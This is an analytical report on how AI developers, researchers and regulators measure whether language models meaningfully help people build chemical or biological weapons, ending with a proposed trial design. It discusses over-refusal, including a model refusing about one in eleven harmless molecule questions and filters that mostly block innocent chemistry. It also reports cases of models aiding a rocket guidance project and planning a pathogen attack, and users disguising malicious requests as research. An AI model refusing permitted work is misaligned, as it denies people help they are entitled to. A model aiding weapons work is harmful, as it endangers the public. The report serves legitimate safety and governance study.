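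The report's chapter on conventional weapons describes a case closer to a practical test, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why, a step that desk trials leave out. Its members already had expertise in the hardware, and Claude provided the software expertise they lacked. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

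Anthropic makes its strongest claim about computer crime, writing that people working alone have attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The stolen data leaves little doubt that the attacks worked, but the number of people they would otherwise have needed is Anthropic's own judgement. In RAND's trial of simulated attacks, models generally made no significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack. Both could be right, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and the models in them were mostly newer than those RAND tested. If models do give people working alone this much help, it is likely to show up first in hacking, since attackers can test each step immediately and need no laboratory.

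Chemical weapons are not among the seven areas of misuse the report covers. The two toxin projects come closest, and the researchers in both mostly described their goals as medical.

### What the expert testers saw

AI companies also hire specialists to look for dangerous answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot in the summer of 2025 before its release. He told The New York Times that the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then planned an attack with it. It was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", he said. The company then added some protections, but he considered them insufficient.

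Relman's remark is the best evidence for uplift in the testers' accounts. If a model can raise a point that a Stanford microbiologist hadn't considered, it can presumably do so for a generalist, who will have overlooked far more. But Relman could judge whether the point was good. Hindustan Times quotes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the historian of weapons programmes, as saying that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

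Other scientists shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper, some of them with publicly available models. One scientist in the American Midwest had asked Google's Deep Research for a virus protocol and received 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Whether it could have done so depends on which parts were wrong.

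In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT how to assemble a deadly pathogen. He got accurate instructions and put the unassembled parts in a box, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. But Esvelt already had expertise in the field, and he stopped before the assembly, which a beginner would probably find hardest.

The newspaper showed the conversations to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who studies biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could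 make a virus at all and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, but he too worried about experienced users.

#### "It was public already"

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all replied that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had found the information in its model's answers public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

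Sanderford's argument is stronger, and the laboratory trials support it. Google's reply would settle the question only if an ordinary user could have found and combined the same facts, but non-experts in the UK AI Security Institute's protocol study were much better at this when they had a model.

Outsiders can't check either side's view of these answers. The newspaper withheld the dangerous details, and a confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the chatbot. The companies have an interest in calling the answers harmless. Esvelt, who has consulted for two of them, wants the industry to restrict much more biological information.

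### The same ten chat logs

Even complete and accurate case files wouldn't be enough to measure uplift. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for a dangerous project, ten succeed, and the police find that all ten had long conversations full of relevant advice. The police would find the same conversations however many people would have succeeded without the model. If ten of 1,000 similar people would have succeeded with only a search engine, the model made no difference. If only two would have, the model made success five times as likely.

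Anthropic's report defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Anthropic's investigators can see only what people did with AI. They can use their experience to estimate the harm people would have caused without it, and may be good at this, but the estimate is still an opinion.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Testers have little reason to send a newspaper a dull or useless answer, and a company writing about misuse will leave out most of what it finds. If a tester holds 300 conversations and 12 are frightening, a reader who sees only those 12 will think the model is far more dangerous than it usually is. Those 12 still matter most to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, because a persistent user could also hold 300 conversations.

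Other gaps could hide serious misuse. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. Anthropic notes that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, and that more sophisticated users can make their requests look like ordinary research. If a doctor mistook a poisoning for a natural death, investigators might never look for a chat log. Reports also mostly miss people who asked a model for help, got stuck and gave up, and their failures would be evidence against uplift.

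Mass attacks were already rare before chatbots, so the lack of a publicly known mass attack doesn't prove that models don't help.

### Who asks, and for what

Case reports are better evidence about demand. OpenAI has banned real users for asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, and police say that attackers consulted chatbots. It is therefore no longer reasonable, as it was before 2025, to doubt that anyone outside a company's test team would make such requests.

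The requests were also quite different from the virus-building tasks that most trials study. Most of the dangerous questions to ChatGPT were about poisons. Anthropic's scientists wanted help with grant applications, data analysis and software. Members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then practised with them and used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them just as much.

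People apparently use models for dangerous projects much as they use them for everything else, to get paperwork, code and practical advice. A company that tests only whether its model can explain how to build a virus would miss most of these uses. Trained people want help as well as beginners, and several of the experts who commented on the testers' conversations and on Anthropic's cases worried most about them. One of these experts, Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

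### Ordinary chemistry by the same standard

Success stories about harmless projects deserve the same scepticism. If an engineer makes a good blue pigment with a model's help and writes about it online, the story shows that one person could do it, but not that the engineer would have failed with a textbook and some videos. People who fail are also less likely to write about it. A more convincing account would include the full conversation, an independent test of the product and the results of similar people who worked without a model.

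Failures can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, with no specialist to ask and no ability to judge the answer himself. He then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations.

The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the model had recommended eating bromide or had mentioned it as a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would have asked.

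## How developers judge whether the help is enough to matter

A company has to decide how well to protect a model before releasing it, usually long before anyone has run a laboratory trial or investigated real misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of how the company's rules have changed, describes the original idea as "if-then", meaning that the company introduces stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain ability.

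### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry together. A model is "High" if it gives novices, by which OpenAI means roughly capable generalists, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

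This wording may change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). CB-1 covers significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For CB-2, the model has to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

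Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a main threshold for all CBRN weapons. In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do less damage.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat |
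| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological one unaided |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly" helping them to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best models of 2023 | Replacing a world-leading specialist |
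| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same | The same | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |

Google DeepMind defines its users by their resources and doesn't mention their education. The definition includes people with little money whether or not they have trained in chemistry, although a model might help these two groups by very different amounts.

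The fixed baselines keep a series of small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose 5% of generalists could finish a project with the tools of 2021, 12% with the best models of 2023, 20% with last year's models and 25% with a new one. The new model adds only 5 percentage points over last year's models, but 20 over the tools of 2021. A company that compared each release only with the previous one might never see a large change. But nobody can now give a control group the internet of 2021, so trials have to approximate it.

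Developers consider competitors' models later, when they choose their safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that a release adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully rise. These conditions matter because if all developers simply matched their competitors, protections would fall to the level of the least careful company.

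#### How much is "meaningful"?

None of the thresholds includes a success rate, so two careful people could disagree about whether a rise from 1% to 3% is enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews automated test results and makes a "holistic judgment". The group can request a laboratory study but doesn't have to. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

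Anthropic set numerical limits for its planning trial in 2025, but says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model's help is enough to matter. This makes the company somewhat less accountable. However, a limit set in advance can be badly chosen, like the unreachable ratio in Opus 4's trial.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked level but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability. Anthropic's policy includes outside reviews of its risk reports. They help most when reviewers can see the unpublished evidence, because the published wording leaves so much open to interpretation.

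### "Shown to help" and "can't rule it out"

A company can add safeguards once it has evidence that a model gives uplift, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model doesn't. The same trial can lead to opposite decisions under these two rules.

Suppose a company thinks a gain of 15 percentage points would matter, and a trial estimates a gain of 10 points with a confidence interval from −5 to 25. The interval includes both zero and 15, so the trial hasn't shown that the model helps, but it hasn't ruled out a gain large enough to matter. Under the first rule the company would release the model without extra safeguards, and under the second it would add them.

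Small trials have wide confidence intervals, so under the first rule a company that runs only small trials is less likely to have to add safeguards, and a company that runs none would never have to. The second rule gives companies a reason to run good studies, because only a good study can justify leaving the safeguards off.

#### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic used the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had judged that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to need only the ordinary protections, but expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it.

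In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a novice making a dangerous virus with the model's help "might be possible". Anthropic had evidence from the planning trial that the model helped with one part of the work, but it remained uncertain whether a novice could complete all of it.

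Two months later, OpenAI went further. It treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

#### From a precaution to a judgement

By April 2026, Anthropic's position was firmer. *Section 2*, the third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold and that Anthropic now relies less on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

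Anthropic still uses cautious language for later models. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, which its summary describes as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". None of these decisions is based on a published trial in which beginners used the model to make something they couldn't have made without it.

OpenAI moved from one standard to the other when it assessed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Evaluators can test hacking by letting a model attack well-protected computers in a simulation, but they can't safely run an equivalent test with a chemical or biological weapon. A decision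 about chemistry or biology may therefore stay at "can't rule it out" for much longer.

### Moving the threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model previously crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant groups, but it must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies.

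The change to the threshold's wording looks like more than a clarification. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Read literally, the old wording would probably have covered these models. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5, the model it found hardest to place below the threshold.

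There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because almost any good research tool significantly helps a well-funded team of biologists, and a model that merely saved them time could have crossed the old threshold. The new test, whether a team could do without a particular kind of specialist, is more precise. Even so, a company that redefines a threshold just as its models approach it should expect outsiders to be suspicious, and it could respond by publishing its verdict under both definitions.

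The change in wording had less practical effect than it suggests, because Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon anyway. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that companies in practice make their decisions in a grey area below the thresholds. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on which bottlenecks a model removes. In chemistry, one such level could be the ability to guide a generalist in working out why a harmless reaction failed. A trial could test that directly, but it could hardly test the whole path to a weapon.

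### How much of the evidence is about chemistry?

Very little of the testing concerns chemistry. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses these tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. It followed this pattern with ChatGPT agent, classifying the model as High for biology and chemistry but discussing only biological harm when it described the missing evidence.

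The weapons chapter of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 likewise reports ten kinds of evaluation, none specifically about chemistry. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could identify in its review of Mythos 5.1 requires a model to design RNA sequences.

If a model reaches the threshold in biology, protecting chemistry as well is cautious and takes little extra testing. But using biology as an indicator could miss a model that is good enough at chemistry to matter but falls short in biology. This is less of a concern for the leading models, which already have the protections, than for smaller or open-weight models that a developer clears on their biology scores.

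Biological weapons also meet the definitions more easily than chemical ones. Anthropic's CB-2 applies to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A chemical doesn't spread from person to person, so it's hard to see how a chemical weapon could qualify, although the threshold formally covers both. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The poisonings that many ChatGPT users asked about fall far below this threshold, so the company has to deal with them through its ordinary usage rules. Google DeepMind's tracked level seems the best fit for chemistry, since it covers attacks that are serious but not catastrophic.

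### Did OpenAI's tests show that o1-preview was safe?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview after concluding that it could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices. OpenAI argued that a model couldn't replace the laboratory skills novices lack. It released the model before finishing a laboratory study it was preparing with Los Alamos, relying instead on three multiple-choice tests.

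Luca Righetti, who later co-authored the Active Site trial, objected that these tests didn't support the conclusion. A test can show that a model is too weak to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. He found that none of the three tests met both conditions.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
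| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | Not reported |
| Planning molecular cloning | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

On the first test, the model did as well as the experts. On the second, nobody could tell whether 69% was good or bad, because OpenAI gave no human score. (The 69% and the 39% come from a nearly final version of the model.)

The model did worse than the experts on the third test, but that test was too hard to be informative. Its questions could take a professional biologist up to an hour, and a model that can't answer them might still be a great help to a beginner with simpler problems. The experts also had software that o1-preview lacked. The American AI Safety Institute later gave models such tools and saw no clear improvement, so the software may not have mattered much. Righetti pointed out that a person working with a model can sometimes do better than the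 model alone.

His argument doesn't show that o1-preview was dangerous, and he didn't claim that it did. The Active Site trial suggests that OpenAI was probably right about novices, but that result came out more than a year later, so it can't justify OpenAI's reasoning in September 2024.

OpenAI has since moved towards Righetti's position. Its 2025 framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get better results from the model. For ChatGPT agent, the company no longer used test scores to argue that novices would get no meaningful help.

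Righetti's standard also has a drawback. Once models pass every test that is clearly easier than helping a novice, no written test can rule out that they would help one. Every new model then needs safeguards until somebody runs a laboratory trial, even if the model wouldn't help anyone.

### The price of caution

Filters that block dangerous chemistry inconvenience people doing ordinary chemistry, even when the model gives beginners no real help. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused about one in eleven of the molecule questions in onepot-Bench 0. A student who only wanted to know how many rings a molecule has would find such a refusal unreasonable.

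Even an accurate filter will block mostly harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. If a filter blocks 1% of a million harmless questions and nine out of ten dangerous ones, 10,000 of the 10,009 questions it blocks are harmless. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the nine could have led to and how much people lost by not getting answers to the 10,000, and the thresholds don't require companies to estimate either.

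Google DeepMind addresses the worry by requiring safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, and OpenAI lists trust-based access among the possible safeguards. Exemptions should work well for a university chemist whose employer can vouch for her, but they are less useful to an engineer making pigments in a rented workshop. He has no institution to vouch for him, yet he is the kind of person who could gain most from the model.

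Wrongly blocking a question also does less harm than a mass poisoning and is easier to reverse. The person can often rephrase the question, look up the answer or use another model. Companies can also relax safeguards later, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened those for biology on one public model in 2026. This is a good argument for temporary caution, but it gets weaker the longer a company keeps the filters without running the trials that could show whether they are necessary.

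Safety requirements also make people wait longer for new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow its releases, although the recent delays were mainly over models acting outside their instructions and had little to do with chemistry.

### What the law requires

Until recently, all these commitments were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

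The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for their most capable models, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with legal requirements in mind, includes these among its "systemic" risks.

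Neither the Californian law nor the European code sets the amount of uplift that would make a model too dangerous to release. Both leave that to the companies and mainly require them to write down their rules and explain their decisions. A company could therefore set a lenient threshold and still comply, though it would have to defend that threshold in public or to a regulator.

SB 53 contains something like a baseline. Information from a model doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if people could get it in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This puts the "it was public already" argument into law, with the same weakness.

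California's SB 53 also sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chemical attack that seriously injured 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger disasters in its own policy and handles the legal definition in a separate document.

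## How to measure uplift in a dangerous field

Nobody can run a trial in which beginners try to make a chemical weapon, so researchers have to pick a harmless task instead. They must also decide who attempts it, what the control group may use and what counts as success, and each of these choices can raise or lower the measured uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running them, and sorted the difficulties into nine problems. Eight have precedents in other kinds of trial, but the ninth is that an AI company can change its model partway through, whereas the drug in a drug trial stays the same.

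### Novices, generalists or experts

Most laboratory trials have recruited novices, and some critics think this is a mistake. A trained chemist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so as models improve at chemistry, experts should benefit before novices do. On this view, trials with experts would give earlier warning than trials with novices, which would show a large effect only after experts had been getting substantial help for some time. The critics add that past attackers often had training. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, for example, probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

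The main reason to study non-specialists is that there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 50 million people with some technical education and 100,000 specialists, and one person in a million in either group would attempt an attack. That gives an average of 50 non-specialist attackers and 0.1 specialist attackers. Once non-specialists succeed more than 0.2% of the time, they account for most of the successful attacks, even if specialists never fail.

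Experts don't always gain first. A trained chemist can do a routine preparation without a model, so a trial of that task would show no uplift for chemists and perhaps a lot for engineers. Experts' gains are most useful as an early warning on tasks that experts also find hard, such as work outside their own specialism.

Trials with experts are harder to run. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes in his post for METR that experts are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define. Experts also differ from each other more than beginners do. A crossover design can deal with this variation. Each chemist does two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, and half of the chemists start with the model.

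A crossover trial needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups, where *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. With a correlation of 0.6, it needs 40 chemists instead of 200. But anything a chemist learns from the model during the first task may carry over to the second, which would shrink the measured difference.

Gupta and colleagues used a partial version of this design. One group wrote plans without a model on the first day and revised them with a model on the second. Another group had a model from the start, and a third never had one. This separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, and in at least one field the two effects went in opposite directions. But nobody revised a plan without a model on the second day, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

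To measure how much models help generalists, it is best to recruit generalists, with a small group of trained chemists for comparison. Generalists are hard to recruit. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and few working engineers could have attended Active Site's eight weeks of weekday sessions. Evening or weekend sessions would probably attract fewer undergraduates and more of the people the safety policies describe.

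### What the control group may use

A control group with "the internet" is harder to define now that search engines include AI summaries. Trials have to block these summaries, so their control groups use a version of the internet that most people no longer use. This is the right comparison for measuring everything a model adds, but it is less useful for estimating what would change if a company withheld its next model.

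People may also refuse to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a survey in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had kept some tasks out of a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The paper proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next one.

This would be easier to run, but it would measure only the latest step and could miss a series of small gains. Adding a third group that uses an older open-weight model would solve the problem. Researchers can store a copy of such a model and give the same one to participants years later, which they can't do with a search engine or most commercial chatbots.

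### A harmless task that needs the same skills

A proxy task is a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first when choosing one. The task must use harmless starting materials and stay safe under any likely mistake, because a beginner may combine the materials wrongly. This rule excludes more tasks in chemistry than in biology, since many ordinary chemicals react dangerously with each other.

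The task should also represent the project that worries people. For example, a trial about a person working alone with little money shouldn't depend on expensive equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest measuring the yield of a non-toxic compound when the concern is whether somebody could make enough of a toxic one. This suits chemistry well because quantity matters so much in that field.

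The Los Alamos researchers suggest making a task hard enough for the control group by adding obstacles such as limited time, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. The first two could work in chemistry, but mislabelling would be reckless. Researchers could instead safely give participants a finished batch that went wrong and its laboratory notes, and ask them to find the cause.

### Safeguards, training and pay

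A trial with safeguards on measures the help ordinary users get, while a trial with them off measures the help the model could give someone who got past them. If a trial with safeguards on finds no uplift, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked its answers. The same problem arises with harmless tasks, since chemical filters sometimes block innocent questions. A cleaner design switches the safeguards off for the main trial and tests separately how well they work. This requires the developer's cooperation, unless the researchers use an open-weight model.

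How much training to give depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. A few hours may be realistic for a casual user, but a determined person could practise for months. Hong and colleagues gave a four-hour course on prompting, reading documents, using images and dealing with invented answers, yet many participants never uploaded an image. They might have learned more by practising on an unrelated preparation, with a real flask to photograph.

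Researchers could also randomise the training, giving half of each group a short course and half a long one. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. For most trials, it would be better to train everyone well and accept that the result applies to practised users.

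Participants' pay affects the result because people who don't care will give up early. A bonus for each completed stage would keep people trying even after the whole project looked out of reach. Both groups need the same terms, and the payment mustn't be so large that people feel unable to leave. But a bonus can't reproduce the motivation of somebody who would work on a project for a year.

### Keeping the groups apart

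If members of the control group secretly use a model, the trial underestimates its effect. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points, and a quarter of the control group use it as effectively as the treatment group. The measured gap falls to 15 points, and the trial needs nearly 80% more people to detect it.

Participants can also copy each other, so Hong and colleagues gave the two groups separate laboratory space and blocked email and messaging. They also recorded what people did on the study's computers, which is better than relying only on a survey. The main analysis should still compare everyone as originally assigned, because removing rule-breakers afterwards can leave groups that differ in honesty or desperation as well as in access to a model.

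Participants know which group they are in, and those without a model may try less hard because they feel cheated. Promising them access after the trial, as the guidelines suggest, could reduce their resentment.

Model updates are another kind of leakage. Four frontier models launched while the Active Site trial ran, according to METR's post, and participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Adding them kept the trial current but mixed several treatments together. Using one fixed set of models gives a clearer result, but those models may be out of date by publication.

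### Scoring each step

A trial that records only final success wastes most of its data if hardly anyone finishes. Hong and colleagues chose an intermediate milestone for each task in advance, but most came late in the work. They added the 22 smaller steps later, and the evidence would have been stronger if they had chosen those before the trial too.

In a chemistry trial, a participant who spoils the first batch could receive a standard sample to purify, so that everyone is tested on every stage. The trial must also record who finished without a replacement sample, because a model that improves performance on each stage separately might still not help anyone complete the whole project.

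Researchers need to test the pass marks on beginners. Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for pipetting on the second day, after few people had passed. After the trial they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because the supplies provided limited how much anyone could make. They did this before learning which samples came from which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favour the models. A longer pilot might have made both changes unnecessary.

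### How many people?

The number of people depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, a common formula for the number in each group is:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the expected success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.645 comes from the 5% test and the 1.282 from the 90% power, and the square of their sum is about 8.56.

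The planners of the Active Site trial expected 18.8% of the control group to finish, against 40.4% of the people with models. The term in square brackets is then 0.153 + 0.241, or about 0.393, and the squared difference is 0.216², or 0.0467. Multiplying 8.56 by 0.393 and dividing by 0.0467 gives about 72 people per group. (A variant of the formula gives the 75 that Hong and colleagues planned for.)

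But only 6.6% of the control group finished. By the same formula, detecting a doubling to 13.2% requires about 350 people per group, because the gap is less than a third as wide and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| Effect to detect | Without the model | With the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Active Site's planners expected | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| A doubling from the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |
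| A gain of 15 points from the observed rate | 6.6% | 21.6% | 88 |
| The gap observed in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 217 |

The third row shows that a trial of roughly the same size could detect a large increase in the uplift from models. The last row shows why even the encouraging cell culture result remained uncertain.

The planners overestimated the control group's success rate on two of the three core tasks. They assumed that 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Their assumption for cell culture, 53%, was close to the actual 55%. A small pilot with real beginners could have caught errors this large, because if ten people each had a 58.5% chance of success, two or fewer would succeed only about 2% of the time.

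Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb in place of power calculations. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest putting at least 100 people in the group with the model, to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such event. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

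### Why 4.16, 1.97 and 1.42 don't form a ranking

People often quote three uplift figures together: 4.16 for the accuracy of novices' answers in Zhang and colleagues' trial, 1.97 for plan scores with Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.42 for success at a typical laboratory task in the Active Site trial. Models may help most with questions, less with plans and least with laboratory work, but we can't conclude that from these figures.

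| Figure | What it compares | Participants | Control group's result | Highest ratio possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | Odds of a correct answer | Novices | About 5% correct | No limit |
| 1.97 | Average marks for a written protocol | PhD biologists | 34% of the marks | 2.9 |
| 1.42 | Chance of success at a hypothetical further task | Beginners in a laboratory | 7% to 78%, depending on the task | About 1.3 to 14 |

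The first figure is an odds ratio, and the corresponding ratio of success rates is about 3.5. The plan score could not have reached either number because its maximum was 2.9.

The three figures also measure different things, and a protocol that scores twice as many marks isn't twice as likely to work. The participants, models and time allowed differed too. The 1.42 is the least certain of the three because its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

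To compare the stages properly, researchers would have to give the same kind of people the same models and test them on questions, a written plan and laboratory work for the same project. They could then report each gain in percentage points, next to the control group's rate. The trial would also show whether people who gain a lot on the written plan gain in the laboratory too.

### A trial in a teaching laboratory

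A chemistry trial could use a preparation that first-year students already do safely, such as making a harmless blue pigment. The university would supply the materials and equipment. A chemist would read each plan before anyone mixed anything and stop unsafe ones without correcting them. The number of unsafe plans in each group would also be a useful result, because bad advice in chemistry can injure people.

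The participants would be 300 engineers, programmers, physicians and other educated adults with no chemistry beyond school. After a day of training in the use of models, a computer would assign them at random to three groups of 100:

- One group has the internet with AI tools blocked.
- One group also has an older open-weight model, which the researchers keep for later trials.
- One group has the internet and a fixed set of the newest models, with chemical filters off.

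If a pilot shows that about 30% of people finish without a model, 100 people per group are enough to detect a rise to 50%. The pilot is also needed to check that the task is neither too easy nor too hard. A few chemistry students working with only the internet would confirm that the task can be done with the equipment and instructions provided.

Participants would work through six stages over several weekends. Anyone who failed a stage would receive what they needed to attempt the next one, but would no longer count as having finished unaided.

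| Stage | What the assessors score |
|---|---|
| Write a plan | Whether it is safe and has no mistake that would ruin the batch |
| Make a small batch | Whether it contains the right pigment |
| Purify it | Purity and yield |
| Check the product | Whether the participant reads the instrument's result correctly |
| Find a fault | Whether the participant explains what spoiled a batch supplied by the researchers |
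| Make ten times as much | Purity and yield again |

Purity is the share of the product that is the intended pigment. Yield is the amount of pigment obtained as a share of the maximum the starting materials could produce. The trial needs to measure both, because a participant could make a lot of impure powder or a tiny amount of pure pigment. If the maximum is 10 grams and a participant makes 8 grams of powder at 50% purity, only 4 grams of it is pigment, so the yield is 40%.

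A reasonable pass mark would be 95% purity and at least 60% of an experienced demonstrator's yield. The main measure would be whether a participant passes both tests on the larger batch without help at any earlier stage. An outside laboratory would measure coded samples without knowing which group had made them.

The results could then be read as follows.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
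| The newest models add 20 points or more to final success | Models give generalists large practical help with this preparation |
| Plans improve, but final success doesn't | Better written advice alone isn't enough, and the stage scores show where people get stuck |
| Small batches improve, but large ones don't | Help with making a sample doesn't extend to making a quantity |
| Both groups with models beat the internet group by about the same amount | Much of the help was available from the older model already |
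| Nearly everyone succeeds, or nearly everyone fails | The task was badly chosen and says little about models |
| The groups finish at about the same rate | Very large help is unlikely, but moderate help remains possible |

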